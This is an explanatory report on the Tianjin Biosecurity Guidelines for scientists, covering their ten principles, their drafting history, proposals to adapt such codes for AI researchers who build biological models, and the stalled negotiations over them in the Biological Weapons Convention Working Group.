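# Biosecurity codes of conduct as a model for AI researchers

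## What is a biosecurity code of conduct, and what do the Tianjin Guidelines ask of scientists?

A biosecurity code of conduct is a written statement of how people who work in biology should behave so that nobody turns their work into a weapon. Academies of science, universities and professional societies have written many over the past two decades. The best known recent model is the Tianjin Biosecurity Guidelines for Codes of Conduct for Scientists, ten short principles that Tianjin University, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security and the InterAcademy Partnership (IAP, a global network of science academies) published in 2021. Since 2025, experts advising the member states of the Biological Weapons Convention have proposed similar codes for AI researchers.

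### Why biologists write codes

Some experiments can serve either medicine or a weapon, and it is often hard to tell in advance which ones. One team trying to control mice as pests accidentally made mousepox, a virus of mice, more virulent. The World Health Organization (WHO) cites the case in its *Global guidance framework for the responsible use of the life sciences* (2022) as an example of a risk that comes from an unexpected result. A regulator reading the team's proposal would have seen only a pest-control project, so the researchers observing the mice were the first people who could notice the risk.

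Biologists use the term dual-use research for work that is done for a good purpose but whose results somebody could use to cause serious harm. Biosafety means measures against accidents, such as a laboratory worker catching the virus under study or carrying it out of the building. Biosecurity means measures against theft, misuse and deliberate release. It covers a misused protocol as well as a stolen vial, since WHO counts data, skills and information among the things to protect, along with the organisms themselves. Codes of conduct appeal to people in this field in large part because an institution can lock up its samples but not what its scientists know.

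The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), in force since March 1975, bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons. *Biological Weapons Convention*, an overview by the United Nations disarmament office (UNODA), lists 189 member countries. The treaty binds states and has no inspectorate, so it applies to individual scientists only through the laws and policies their own countries adopt.

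Codes are supposed to help fill that gap by building a culture of responsibility, in which members of a profession habitually consider how their work could cause harm and act on it without being forced. The argument for relying on scientists is that they are closest to the work, but many of them do not consider how it could be misused. Australia told a BWC meeting in 2005 that many of its scientists in dual-use areas did not consider that their work could help a weapons programme. *Towards an Aspirational (Ethical) Code under the Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention* (Dando, Novossiolova and colleagues, 2021) quotes this passage at length. WHO's *Questions and answers on governing dual-use research* (2026) still warned that many researchers may not fully recognise when their work has this potential. Australia concluded that a code helps only if somebody also teaches scientists that it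 exists and why it matters.

### Ideals, advice and rules

The sociologist Brian Rappert pointed out in 2004 that people who disagree about codes are sometimes talking about different things, and he proposed a classification of codes. *Building and implementing a multi-level system of ethical code for biologists* (Xue, Shang and Zhang, 2021) follows his classification closely in its review of codes in the life sciences.

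Some codes state the ideals of a good practitioner, such as honesty or doing no harm, and leave readers to work out how to apply them. The Hippocratic Oath is the usual example. A biosecurity example is IAP's 2005 Statement on Biosecurity, a set of five principles that 68 national academies endorsed. Other codes give advice on how to apply the ideals. The Royal Netherlands Academy of Arts and Sciences wrote one with sections on publication policy, oversight and the shipping of materials, and the Dutch government described it as a contribution to raising awareness. A third kind of code sets enforceable rules about which acts are acceptable or unacceptable, and is linked to the law or to a contract, such as an employment contract.

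Rappert used the phrase "code of conduct" only for the advisory kind, but people ordinarily use it for all of these. A quick way to classify a code is to check what happens to a person who ignores it. For most codes in biology, nothing happens unless an employer, a funder or a legislature has adopted the text.

Xue and colleagues think the different kinds of code should fit together. The BWC's members would agree on a statement of ideals, each country would turn it into advice suited to its own laws, and individual institutions would write rules that people could lose their jobs for breaking. Under this scheme, an unenforceable international text is a reasonable first step because institutions add enforceable rules later. But the scheme depends on countries and institutions taking those later steps, and Xue and colleagues report that voluntary codes have often not been implemented effectively.

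Codes also differ in whether they address individuals or organisations. Firms that make DNA to order have formed associations whose members screen new customers and their orders, and promise to buy synthetic genes only from companies that do the same. The code that the G7 governments issued in 2023 for developers of advanced AI also lists actions for organisations, with nothing for individual researchers to sign. Xue and colleagues doubt that the gene companies' model would carry over to universities and government laboratories, because it relies on market interest. A gene synthesis firm has commercial reasons to avoid supplying a terrorist, but a university virologist has no customers to lose. Xue and colleagues therefore argue that moral education may be more useful in those settings.

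The Tianjin Guidelines address persons first, and institutions second.

### The ten principles

The official text is a two-page annex to a United Nations working paper, China and Pakistan's *The Tianjin Biosecurity Guidelines for Codes of Conduct for Scientists* (2021).

1. Ethical standards. Scientists should respect human life and social ethics. They have a "special responsibility" to use biology for peaceful purposes and to guard against malicious uses, including those that damage the environment.
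2. Laws and norms. Scientists should know and obey the laws, treaties and norms that apply to biological research, the ban on biological weapons among them. The drafters also encourage scientists and their professional bodies to help improve legislation.
3. Responsible conduct of research. Scientists should promote integrity, try to prevent misconduct, and be aware that others could use their science to develop weapons. A final sentence calls for measures against the misuse of products, data, expertise and equipment, without naming anyone who should take them.
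4. Respect for research participants. Scientists should protect the welfare of their human and non-human subjects. This is ordinary research ethics and has little to do with weapons.
5. Research process management. Scientists should identify and manage risks, and consider biosecurity at every stage of a project. Together with their institutions they should set up oversight and operating rules.
6. Education and training. Scientists and their professional associations, in industry as well as academia, should keep the community trained in the relevant laws and obligations, with help from the social sciences and humanities. Scientists should have regular training in ethics.
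7. Dissemination of findings. Scientists and journals should balance the benefits of publishing a result against the harm it could do.
8. Public engagement. Scientists and scientific organisations should explain biology to the public, risks included, and respond to people's concerns. Scientists should also speak up for peaceful uses and work together to prevent misuse.
9. Role of institutions. Research bodies, funders and regulators should make sure that nobody uses their expertise, equipment or facilities for harmful ends. They should have processes for monitoring and reducing risks, and a system for training scientists.
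10. International cooperation. Scientists and institutions should collaborate across borders, share good practice in biosecurity and offer their expertise when a biological threat appears.

The principles say little about governments. The ninth mentions regulators, and the preamble encourages governments, scientists and research institutions to work elements of the text into their own practices and regulations. A footnote defines "scientists" broadly, as practitioners whose work includes biological science, and it covers people who fund, teach, plan, manage or oversee that work, in companies as well as universities. A grant officer who does no lab work therefore counts as a scientist. On a plain reading, so does a programmer who trains an AI model on protein sequences, though probably not one who trains a general chatbot.

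The Tianjin Guidelines mainly address intentional misuse. A closing note describes biosafety, the prevention of unintentional harm, as equally important and closely related.

The Tianjin Guidelines omit two duties that appear in older codes. Under IAP's 2005 Statement, scientists should refuse research that has only harmful consequences, and should raise concerns with the appropriate people if they learn of activities that violate the BWC. The chemists' code that served as a model for Tianjin includes a similar duty to report misuse to the authorities. The ten Tianjin principles ask biologists to be aware of risks, manage them and weigh them before publishing, but don't explicitly ask them to report a colleague's misuse. The general duty to guard against misuse might cover reporting, and an institution could add an explicit rule when it writes its own code.

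The drafters intended the Guidelines as a template that people writing or revising a code could add to. China and Pakistan encourage everyone concerned to adopt them voluntarily and adapt them to their own situation. The text binds no one, no body monitors whether scientists follow it, and there are no sanctions for ignoring it, so in terms of enforcement it is a statement of ideals with some advice.

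### How the text came about

China brought a first draft of a code to a BWC meeting in 2015 and, jointly with Pakistan, submitted a version to the treaty's Review Conference in 2016. Experts at Tianjin University's Center for Biosafety Research and Strategy had written it. In June 2018 the Chinese government, the university and the BWC's small support office held an international workshop in Tianjin. About 100 people from more than 20 countries discussed what the principles should be, whom they should address and how anyone would put them into practice, and by the account of Xue and colleagues they reached no consensus. They did get a name. Ljupčo Jivan Gjorgjinski, a former chair of the BWC's meetings, suggested putting "Tianjin" in the title in recognition of the hosts, as Wang, Song and Zhang (2021), in *Tianjin Biosecurity Guidelines for codes of conduct for scientists*, recount. (Weiwen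 Zhang, of the Tianjin centre, is an author of both papers, so this is partly a history by participants.)

The 2021 text came out of a different process. From January, the Tianjin centre worked on it with the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, an American research group, and with IAP. Wang and colleagues acknowledge support from the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs and the US Department of State. A State Department office supported the American side's work, according to Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *International Guidelines for Biosecurity Ethics*. The partners held an online workshop on 8 April, collected written comments, and brought the participants back on 26 May to agree on a text. More than 20 scientists and governance experts took part, from 16 countries according to Wang and colleagues, or 15 according to the slides in Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's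 *Developing Ethical Standards for Life Science Researchers*.

The wording softened between 2018 and 2021. In the version that China and Pakistan proposed in 2018, which Dando and colleagues reprint, institutions "shall" monitor research in real time and set up independent committees to review risks. By 2021 they "should" have "appropriate mechanisms and processes". The earlier draft had scientists limit or prohibit the spread of results that non-state actors might abuse, but the final version has them strike a balance. It also drops the academic community's duty to denounce misconduct publicly. Dando and colleagues had also recommended aiming most of the principles at individual practitioners, as the chemists had done, and nine of the ten now open with "Scientists". The softer text is presumably easier for institutions in many countries to accept, but it also gives them fewer firm obligations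 to enforce.

The InterAcademy Partnership (IAP) endorsed the Guidelines on 7 July 2021. Its statements committee reviewed the text, and its steering committee signed on behalf of more than 140 member academies. The endorsement carries some weight because academies write national codes, but it was not independent. IAP reports in *IAP endorses Tianjin Biosecurity Guidelines* that its coordinator, Peter McGrath, had helped draft and edit the text and plan the workshops. China and Pakistan then asked the members of the Biological Weapons Convention to endorse the Guidelines.

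### The chemists' example

The Johns Hopkins slides list three documents that inspired the Tianjin Guidelines: the Chinese and Pakistani draft, IAP's 2005 Statement, and The Hague Ethical Guidelines for chemists. The Tianjin drafters most hoped to emulate the chemists' text.

In 2014, Germany proposed something like a Hippocratic Oath for chemists, and the member states of the Chemical Weapons Convention welcomed the idea that December. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which implements the treaty, then used German funding to host two workshops in 2015, attended by 18 and 33 people. OPCW's *Report of the Second Workshop on Ethical Guidelines* (2015) includes an analysis of 142 existing codes relevant to chemistry. Their wording varied with the type of organisation behind them, such as a chemical company or a learned society, but hardly at all by region. The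 participants concluded that the codes had a lot in common, but that whoever intends to use a code has to write it.

So they wrote elements that others could use in their own codes. The core element of OPCW's *The Hague Ethical Guidelines* is that chemistry should benefit humankind and protect the environment. Eight more cover subjects such as education, accountability and oversight. A code built from them need not mention chemical weapons. In 2016, 30 scientists from 18 countries met in Kuala Lumpur and drafted a Global Chemists' Code of Ethics, the first international code to use the elements (OPCW, 2016). The International Union of Pure and Applied Chemistry (IUPAC), the discipline's world body, endorsed the guidelines. So did a trade association representing over 1,300 chemical distributors, according to OPCW's *International Chemical Trade Association Endorses Hague Ethical Guidelines*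 (2022).

In a 2022 article on the InterAcademy Partnership's website, supporters of the Tianjin Guidelines attribute part of this success to the OPCW's backing and argue that the BWC should do the same for biologists. This makes sense, because a document that depends on others to adopt it needs someone whose job is to keep promoting it. The OPCW had a building for the workshops and staff to run them. Its Director-General announced the result to the treaty's Executive Council and asked governments to pass it on to education ministries and scientific communities. Ten years later the organisation was still promoting the text, in a brochure also titled *The Hague Ethical Guidelines* (2025).

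The OPCW can't have been the whole explanation. IUPAC had been working on codes with it since 2004 and had already drafted guiding principles, so the profession was partly persuaded before Germany made its proposal. And "success" here means that associations endorsed the text and teachers used it in training chemists, which doesn't show that any chemist behaved differently. Still, biologists have no counterpart to the OPCW. The BWC has only a small Implementation Support Unit, and its members make decisions by consensus.

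## Who wants AI researchers to adopt such a code, and what would it ask of them?

The most explicit request so far for an AI counterpart to the Tianjin Guidelines came from an expert briefing run by the BWC's small support unit. On 26 November 2025, the unit and UNIDIR, the United Nations institute for disarmament research, held an online panel on AI tools that help design molecules and organisms. UNIDIR's event page (2025) lists Cassidy Nelson, director of biosecurity policy at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, among the speakers.

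Nelson called the Guidelines excellent but "heavily oriented towards wet-lab scientists", meaning people who handle real organisms and chemicals. In Nelson's view a major source of risk is now computer scientists and AI engineers who have no training in biosecurity. According to UNIDIR's *Panelists' Recommendations*, Nelson wanted the treaty's members to add "professionals in artificial intelligence and computational biology" to a passage on voluntary codes that they were negotiating. They should also encourage the AI sectors in their own countries to adopt codes analogous to Tianjin, specifically for training and releasing biological foundation models. (A foundation model is a large model that other people adapt to many tasks. A biological one learns from material such as gene and protein sequences.)

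The Guidelines' broad definition of a scientist, given in a footnote, arguably covers some of these people already. But an engineer who has never heard of the BWC is unlikely to realize that a text for biologists also applies to AI work, so naming the profession might help. The request for separate codes goes further, since the ten principles contain nothing specific about training or releasing a model.

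Codes of conduct were a small part of Nelson's proposals. Nelson mainly recommended that a planned scientific advisory body take up AI first, because AI models change within weeks and diplomatic cycles last years. Nelson also wanted governments to treat cloud computing and secure access to models as a form of aid, so that poorer countries could use advanced tools without anyone publishing sensitive model weights, the learned numbers that make a trained model work.

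Geoffrey Otim, the founder of SynBio Africa, asked the same panel for something more like a regulatory scheme. Otim's "AI-Biodesign Safety Framework" would harmonise filters that block dangerous outputs, definitions of "red zones", guidelines on developers' responsibilities, and expectations for audits. It would also include risk-tiered access, which generally means that the more dangerous a tool is, the fewer people can use it. Otim also wanted the framework to help researchers in the Global South get safeguarded tools.

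The two proposals overlap, since Otim's framework includes guidelines for developers. The main difference is that Otim also recommends audits to check whether developers comply, while a voluntary code relies on them to do so. But Otim's recommendation doesn't name an auditor, and a treaty without an inspectorate can't easily supply one.

### The INHR recommendations

On 12 December 2025, INHR launched a longer list of proposals in Geneva, *Recommendations to Governments on Mitigating AIxBio Risks* (2025). INHR is a civil society group registered in the United States with a branch in Geneva. With the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, it hosts a dialogue among Chinese, American and other experts, mostly about military AI. As part of that dialogue, a working group on AI and biology convened in May 2024, and the list's 20 recommendations come from those discussions.

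Fourteen organisations endorsed the text, INHR included. Two of them, Tianjin University's biosafety centre and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, had helped write the Tianjin Guidelines. The programme for the launch, INHR's *Mitigating Risks from AI x Biosecurity* (2025), has a speaker from each: Zhang Weiwen from Tianjin and Anita Cicero from Johns Hopkins. (CNAS experts took part in the drafting, but CNAS doesn't endorse documents as an institution.)

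Under recommendation 4, governments should involve AI and biotechnology companies in working out future national measures, "including codes of conduct and any necessary regulations". These would apply to highly capable general-purpose models and to biological models with capabilities of concern. The measures should include standards for testing a model before deployment and "responsible scaling" programmes, in which a developer commits to stronger precautions once a model's abilities pass certain thresholds. For biological models, they could include a biosecurity risk assessment before development starts.

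The only link between INHR's text and the Tianjin Guidelines is a footnote to the words "codes of conduct", which calls the guidelines "a useful example and precedent" for preventing misuse without hindering good research. INHR doesn't recommend that AI researchers adopt the ten principles, and most of the measures it lists concern what companies do with models, whereas the guidelines address individuals first. The praise also isn't independent, because it was endorsed by a Chinese and an American institution that had produced the guidelines together. Still, the two institutions agreed in late 2025 that the guidelines were a reasonable starting point for AI, and there are few such texts to choose from.

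Recommendation 11 covers cases where competition between companies prevents an industry from voluntarily adopting the best safety practices. INHR says governments should consider mandates and incentives in these cases, as long as they balance safety against the risk of suppressing innovation. The worry is that a company that delays a product for testing may lose customers to a rival that doesn't. Each company might then skip a precaution that all of them would accept if everyone had to take it. INHR only asks governments to "consider the utility" of mandates. It is firmer in recommendation 6, which would have governments require regular safety evaluations for the capabilities that could cause the worst harm.

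### Earlier calls for a code

AI researchers had discussed the general idea well before anyone connected it with Tianjin. In a 2018 report on malicious uses of AI, a group of AI and security researchers named a culture of responsibility as one of four priorities for further work. They asked what role ethical standards should play, who should enforce them, and how to keep them from becoming mere public relations. They also suggested better ethics teaching for future developers and a study of how other fields protect whistleblowers. They treated biology mainly as a field to learn from, for example from its long argument about whether to publish experiments that make organisms more dangerous.

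They left these questions open, and others later took up parts of them. *Reducing malicious use of synthetic media research* (2019) looked at biosafety as a possible model for machine-learning researchers whose work could help people fake images, audio or video. It lists practices such as set procedures, training, outside audits and a laboratory safety officer who enforces the rules. It also cautions that a practice can exist in a field without being widespread or effective. Some companies later wrote their own safety policies. Bloomfield, Pannu and colleagues (2024) note in *AI and biosecurity* that Google DeepMind's policy includes commitments to test for biosecurity risks. But a company's policy no longer applies to engineers who leave for another employer.

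The chemists' code, The Hague Ethical Guidelines, entered the discussion in 2022. Sean Ekins, who runs a drug-discovery company, warned with Fabio Urbina, Filippa Lentzos and Cédric Invernizzi that AI for designing medicines could also help design chemical weapons, and they suggested learning from the guidelines. The company's scientists admitted that the possibility of misuse had never occurred to them, partly because they worked on computers. Their admission gives some support to Nelson's view of who lacks training, although it comes from only one company.

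The warning brought Ekins a great deal of attention, but he does not report that it led to a code. In *Dual Use of Artificial Intelligence-powered Drug Discovery*, he lists contacts with the White House, a workshop held by the OPCW and the chemists' union IUPAC, and a telephone call from the FBI. A 2023 follow-up paper by the same four researchers made ten recommendations, the first of which was to learn from The Hague Ethical Guidelines. Others included ethics training for computing students, limits on access to models, and regulation of software. In the slides' closing points, Ekins emphasizes oversight and weighing benefits and risks before starting work. He adds more ethics training as a postscript, with a question mark.

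Protein designers did write a code. Proteins do much of the work in living cells, and AI has made it far easier to design new ones, for vaccines and medicines but potentially also for toxins. The Institute for Protein Design at the University of Washington held a summit on the subject in October 2023. The statement that grew out of it, *Community Values, Guiding Principles, and Commitments for the Responsible Development of AI* (2024), contains ten voluntary commitments. Signatories agree to:

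- refrain from research that is likely to cause overall harm or enable misuse;
- buy synthetic DNA only from companies that screen orders for dangerous sequences;
- evaluate their software for risks, and try to reduce the ones they find;
- report concerning research practices.

The remaining commitments include helping during disease outbreaks, improving DNA screening and meeting regularly to review risks. Openness stays the default, and one suggested way of carrying out the commitments is to limit a system's release only where it has meaningful risks that nobody can resolve. The ten Tianjin principles have no explicit equivalent to the duty to report.

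When UW Medicine's *Protein designers join call for responsible AI development* (2024) announced the statement, more than 100 senior scientists from over 20 countries had signed it as individuals, not on behalf of their institutions. The Institute for Protein Design's *Responsible AI in Protein Science* puts the 2024 total at over 170 research team leaders, and the list had 186 names by April 2025. GeekWire reported that no Google DeepMind researchers were among the early signers, but the 2025 list includes two of them.

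Cicero and Tom Inglesby of the Johns Hopkins center signed the statement as supporters but soon said it wasn't enough. Both co-wrote the 2024 article by Bloomfield and colleagues, which calls the statement a crucial first step. The article argues that nobody relies on scientists' voluntary promises alone to keep live Ebola virus safe, and that biological AI models shouldn't be an exception. Developers are under pressure to publish quickly, they often know little about biosecurity, and there is no standard way to evaluate the risks. Bloomfield and colleagues therefore want governments to require an independent evaluation before release, but only for a narrow class of models, those trained with enormous computing power on very large biological datasets or with less computing power on especially sensitive data.

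Many protein designers would rather put the checks at the point where companies manufacture DNA. Rosetta Commons (2025), a community that develops protein-design software, told policymakers that there was little empirical evidence of the risks from purely computational work. It wanted to give priority to security at the manufacturing stage because a designed molecule can't hurt anyone until somebody makes it. Bloomfield and colleagues argue that screening DNA orders is essential but that a determined buyer may get around it, and that in 2024 no country legally required it.

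A January 2025 workshop, reported in *Responsible Biodesign Workshop*, built on the commitments by recommending actions for scientists, policymakers and funders. In June 2026, *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping*, an open letter co-organised by the Foundation for American Innovation, called on Congress to make DNA screening mandatory. It was signed by the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and by two signatories of the earlier commitments, the protein designer David Baker and Microsoft's Eric Horvitz, who had promised in 2024 to buy DNA only from companies that screen. The law would impose duties on makers of DNA and of synthesis machines, but leave AI developers' own conduct to voluntary commitments.

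### Biology only, or all of AI?

People who say that AI researchers should adopt a code like the biologists' can mean a narrow code that covers AI work touching biology, or a broad one that covers all advanced AI research.

Nelson supports the narrow version, and the protein designers support an even narrower one that covers only their own specialty. World Economic Forum (2025) also takes the narrow view, calling for a culture of responsibility in AI-enabled biotechnology that includes startups, funders and publishers as well as scientists. A biosecurity group within the Global Health Security Agenda, a partnership of nearly 70 countries, is a looser fit. Its statement about AI, *APP3 Statement on the Importance of Biosafety and Biosecurity*, supports the Tianjin Guidelines but asks AI developers for technical safeguards rather than a code.

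The 2018 group favored the broad version. Its members worried about hacking, propaganda and physical attacks, and wanted AI researchers in general to take responsibility for misuse. INHR falls in between because its recommendations apply to general-purpose models as well as biological ones, but address only biological harms with a potential global impact. No request made to the BWC is for the broad version, which makes sense because the BWC is a treaty about biological weapons.

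*Dual-use artificial intelligence and biology* (Hanke, Rath and colleagues, 2026) offers one good argument for keeping the code narrow. Developers often build a biological model for one purpose, so they know before training roughly what it will be able to do, whereas a general-purpose model can develop dangerous abilities that no one intended. It is much easier to ask researchers to anticipate misuse when they know what they are making.

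But a code that covered only makers of biological models would miss a large part of the problem. The 2026 open letter notes that AI systems now outperform PhD-level virologists on questions about laboratory procedures in the virologists' own specialties. A general chatbot could help someone make a biological weapon even if its engineers had never trained a model on a gene sequence. INHR's scope handles this better than Nelson's, but it would mean asking many more people to learn about biosecurity.

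Apart from the protein designers, most supporters of the narrow version work in biosecurity or health security, and they know each other. Nelson and Zhang, for example, both signed the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI x Bio Statement* (2025). The chemists who met at the OPCW concluded that a code has to be written by the people who intend to use it, and AI engineers haven't written this one. Recommendation 4 would at least partly address this by bringing AI companies into the deliberations.

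### An illustration: one model and the ten principles

Suppose a university team is about to train a model on virus sequences and plans to publish the weights for anyone to download. The model is meant to predict which mutations would let a virus escape human antibodies, so that vaccine designers can prepare for new variants. Models with this purpose exist.

Four of the Tianjin principles carry over directly. The team should work for peaceful ends (principle 1), obey the law (2), get regular training (6) and share good practice with colleagues abroad (10). Training might help them most, if they are as unaware of misuse as Ekins's company was. Hanke and colleagues found no legally binding requirements designed to reduce the misuse of biological AI models, so obeying the law adds little to what everybody must already do.

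Two principles don't help the team decide whether to train the model or release it. Principle 4 protects research participants, and this project has none unless some of the data come from patients. Under Principle 8, the team would explain its work to the public, which is a good habit.

The other four principles are relevant but need rewriting. Principle 3 calls for measures against the misuse of "biological products, data, expertise, or equipment". An AI version would have to add model weights to that list and specify who is responsible for the measures.

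Under Principle 5, scientists should consider biosecurity at all stages of research. For this team, the principle would have to name those stages as choosing data, training, testing and release, because it is easiest to act before training. Hanke and colleagues propose a review at that point if the developers can reasonably expect the model to have a capability of concern, or if they plan to train it on sensitive pathogen data. Experts rank predicting immune escape high among worrying capabilities, so this team would need a review. Reviewers would weigh the risks against the benefits and recommend proportionate precautions, such as leaving some data out or controlling who can use the finished model. Hanke and colleagues want the process to be voluntary at first. If it proves effective and feasible, they want it to become compulsory for models that could cause pandemic-level harm.

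Under principle 9, institutions should have processes for monitoring and reducing risks. The university probably has a biosafety committee, but its procedures are for laboratory experiments. Hanke and colleagues consider the existing frameworks unsuitable for AI models. The rewritten principle would call for reviewers who understand both the biology and the software. It would also involve funders, who could ask about misuse before paying for the training.

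Principle 7 needs the most work. Under it, scientists should balance benefit and harm when they publish. They can leave a detail out of a paper, but publishing a model's weights releases the whole model permanently, and other people can then retrain it. The developers of Evo, a model trained on genomes, left viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms out of its training data, and then published the weights. The precaution was easy to undo, because within weeks, according to Bloomfield and colleagues, other scientists had retrained Evo with data on viruses that infect humans, though these were from a harmless family.

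Under the current Tianjin wording, the team could consider the risks carefully, decide that the benefit to vaccine research outweighs them, and publish everything. A usable version of principle 7 would therefore have the team test what the model can do both before and after retraining, and would specify when to withhold the weights and offer supervised access instead. The protein designers' commitments already cover part of this, with evaluation before release and limits on systems whose risks nobody can resolve. *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models* also argues for evaluating the most dangerous capabilities before deployment.

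## Has the Biological Weapons Convention adopted the Tianjin Guidelines?

The Convention has not adopted the Tianjin Guidelines. In September 2021, China and Pakistan asked the treaty's members to endorse them, and five years later the members were still arguing over one sentence about them in an unfinished draft. The same draft contains the passage on voluntary codes that Nelson wanted to extend to AI professionals.

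### From the first proposal to the 2022 conference

The members accepted the general idea of codes long ago, but agreeing on a particular text has been much harder. At their 2006 Review Conference, a meeting held roughly every five years to take stock of the treaty, they agreed that codes of conduct and self-regulation help to raise awareness, and called on one another to support writing and adopting codes. China and Pakistan quote this language in their 2021 working paper, which is on the website of China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs.

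China wrote the first draft in 2015, though slides from the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2023) credit it to China and Pakistan together. That draft led to the "Model Code of Conduct for Biological Scientists", which the two governments submitted in 2016. According to the InterAcademy Partnership (2022), the scientists who drafted the Tianjin Guidelines in 2021 started from the Model Code. The Guidelines therefore came from governments as well as scientists, and China and Pakistan later took the rewritten code back to Geneva.

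Li Song, China's disarmament ambassador, presented the finished Tianjin Guidelines at a BWC meeting on 2 September 2021. CGTN (2021), a Chinese state broadcaster, called them the first international initiative to carry Tianjin's name and "mainly initiated by China". That fairly describes where the idea came from, but it was an awkward way to promote a text that also needed American support.

The timing was also awkward. The Arms Control Association's *China, Pakistan Press BWC on New Guidelines* notes that the request came a week after American intelligence agencies published a summary of their views on the origin of COVID-19. The agencies judged that nobody had developed the virus as a weapon, but disagreed about where it came from. The United States still went on to argue for endorsement.

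When the InterAcademy Partnership endorsed the Guidelines, it explained that the drafters had always planned to take the text to the Ninth Review Conference, where they hoped it would gain wider international recognition. The conference met from 28 November to 16 December 2022 and ended without endorsing the Guidelines, despite American support.

Agreement was difficult that year because Russia had invaded Ukraine and was accusing the United States of funding suspicious biological facilities there. Richard Guthrie, who has written daily reports from BWC meetings since 2006 under the name CBW Events, describes how the confrontation had already dominated the preparatory talks. The conference took decisions by consensus, so any country could block any sentence. This helps to explain why the Guidelines weren't adopted, but it doesn't prove that the dispute over Ukraine was the cause, because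 one country's objection to the text itself would have been enough.

The conference did set up the BWC Working Group to recommend ways of strengthening the treaty. In 2026, Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the conference, still called its result an achievement "against all odds" (quoted in CBW Events, *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group*, 2026). The question of the Guidelines moved to the Working Group.

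### How the Working Group decides

The group is open to all States Parties and is chaired by the Brazilian ambassador Frederico Meyer. It covers seven topics, including verification, aid to poorer members and developments in science, and must put its recommendations into one report for the 2027 Review Conference. It adopts that report by consensus, which in practice means that nobody objects.

Meyer marks a passage yellow in the draft when delegates accept it in informal talks, and green when they accept it again in a formal meeting. Uncoloured text is still in dispute, and square brackets mark proposals that at least one delegation has not accepted.

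Even green text is agreed only provisionally, or *ad referendum* in diplomatic terms. Each delegation accepts a passage on the assumption that everyone will later accept the whole report. If that doesn't happen, no delegation has to stand by what it accepted.

Under consensus, a single country can block a passage, which gives delegations a reason to withhold agreement on one passage until others accept another. An automatic transcript of a meeting on 18 August 2026, the United Nations' *4th Meeting, 9th Session of the Working Group*, records an example. Meyer asked several times whether yellow text about a planned scientific advisory body could turn green, meaning agreed. Russia replied that it would agree once other delegations let a paragraph elsewhere in the draft turn green. Meyer observed that Russia seemed to be the only country taking this approach.

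Members could therefore agree on a sentence about the Guidelines and still see it dropped because they had failed to agree about trade sanctions. Even if they adopted the report, it contains only recommendations, and the 2027 Review Conference would still have to act on them.

### From "welcome" to "delete"

Supporters of the Tianjin Guidelines made early progress in this round. On 13 August 2025, China, Pakistan and Brazil made a joint statement on them, which UNODA lists among that month's session papers. By October, the chair's draft, the BWC Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025), included a separate paragraph on the Guidelines.

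In paragraph 8 of that draft, the states encourage one another to promote a culture of responsibility among "relevant national professionals" through voluntary codes of conduct, bioethics teaching and other ways of raising awareness. In paragraph 9, they "welcome" the Tianjin Guidelines as "one of the useful models", which anyone concerned may use voluntarily in practices, protocols and regulations.

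Under this wording, the states would encourage voluntary codes and welcome a voluntary model for them, but a country that did nothing would not be in breach. Paragraph 10 gives the sentence a little more weight. Under that paragraph, the states would explore, with help from the treaty's support unit where appropriate, measures for "wider adherence to relevant recognised guidelines". If the Tianjin text counted as recognised, the unit would have some basis for promoting it, as the OPCW has promoted the chemists' guidelines.

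Paragraph 8 names no profession, so a "relevant" professional could be an AI engineer who works on protein models or a science teacher. The draft's recommendations on science refer to "emerging and converging technologies" but do not name AI. Nelson's amendment, proposed the following month, would have removed the doubt, but Nelson was an outside expert, so a government would have had to take up the idea.

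When delegates read through the draft on 8 December 2025, the United States said it could not agree to a paragraph that endorsed the Tianjin Guidelines and mentioned no others. Guthrie, in CBW Events' *The opening day of the Seventh Session of the BWC Working Group* (2025), presents this as an example of national politics changing a country's position in Geneva. American diplomats had argued for endorsement in 2022, when Joe Biden was president, and Donald Trump had since taken office.

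The American complaint has some merit. The InterAcademy Partnership's 2005 Statement and WHO's framework are also serious guidance, and a treaty that names only one text gives that text an advantage. The phrase "one of the useful models" implies that others exist but doesn't name them. But the members could have answered the complaint by naming two or three others in the paragraph.

Delegates also disagreed that day about the word "voluntary". Western European delegations thought it unnecessary where states were only encouraging something, and feared that it might weaken the encouragement. Russia and others wanted to distinguish clearly between what is obligatory and what isn't. The disagreement concerned the whole draft, but it matters for codes because the word appears in paragraphs 8 and 9.

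By August 2026 the American position had hardened. When the group went through the latest draft on the 17th, the United States proposed deleting the sentence that mentioned the Guidelines. That sentence now used the verb "acknowledge". Iran wanted the group to "take note" of the Guidelines instead, which in UN usage implies neither approval nor disapproval. China pointed out that an earlier text had used "endorse", and said it could not accept anything weaker than "acknowledge". Russia described itself, in Guthrie's paraphrase, as "tangentially opposed" to the American position, which presumably means it wanted to keep the sentence.

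China had already weakened its request from "endorse" to "acknowledge", and two countries were asking for even less. Iran's wording would still name the Guidelines in the report, so someone promoting them could at least cite it. The other country wanted the reference deleted, which would leave nothing to cite.

The United States first objected to endorsing the Tianjin Guidelines alone, then wanted no mention of them at all. CBW Events gives no American explanation for the change. A dislike of singling out one text doesn't fully explain it, because "acknowledge" is hardly an endorsement and adding other names was still possible. The guidelines' Chinese name and sponsorship are an obvious possible reason.

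Some of this opposition may have little to do with China or with codes. In the same session, the United States was the only delegation to oppose letting donors that are not member states, such as the European Union, pay into a cooperation fund, and Guthrie thought this seemed to reflect a change of national policy. The United States was also the only delegation that would not join a consensus on wording about geographical representation and gender balance among scientific advisers. A delegation that is cutting text in several places may cut a sentence about voluntary guidelines without giving much thought to biosecurity.

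In Guthrie's accounts, delegates argued over which verb to use and whether to name the Guidelines at all, but none objected to the ten principles. The history is therefore poor evidence that governments reject those principles. It better shows how, once states negotiate over such a text, its chances can come to depend on who sponsored it, who governs in Washington, and how talks on unrelated subjects are going.

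Guthrie's reports on the rest of the August session mention no settlement of the dispute and no proposal to name AI professionals in the passage on codes. The support unit circulated a further revision, Rev.7, with all the session's edits on 27 August. By the unit's count, 93.5 per cent of the text was then green or yellow, but the rest included some of the hardest questions, such as the role of consensus in the new bodies the report would create.

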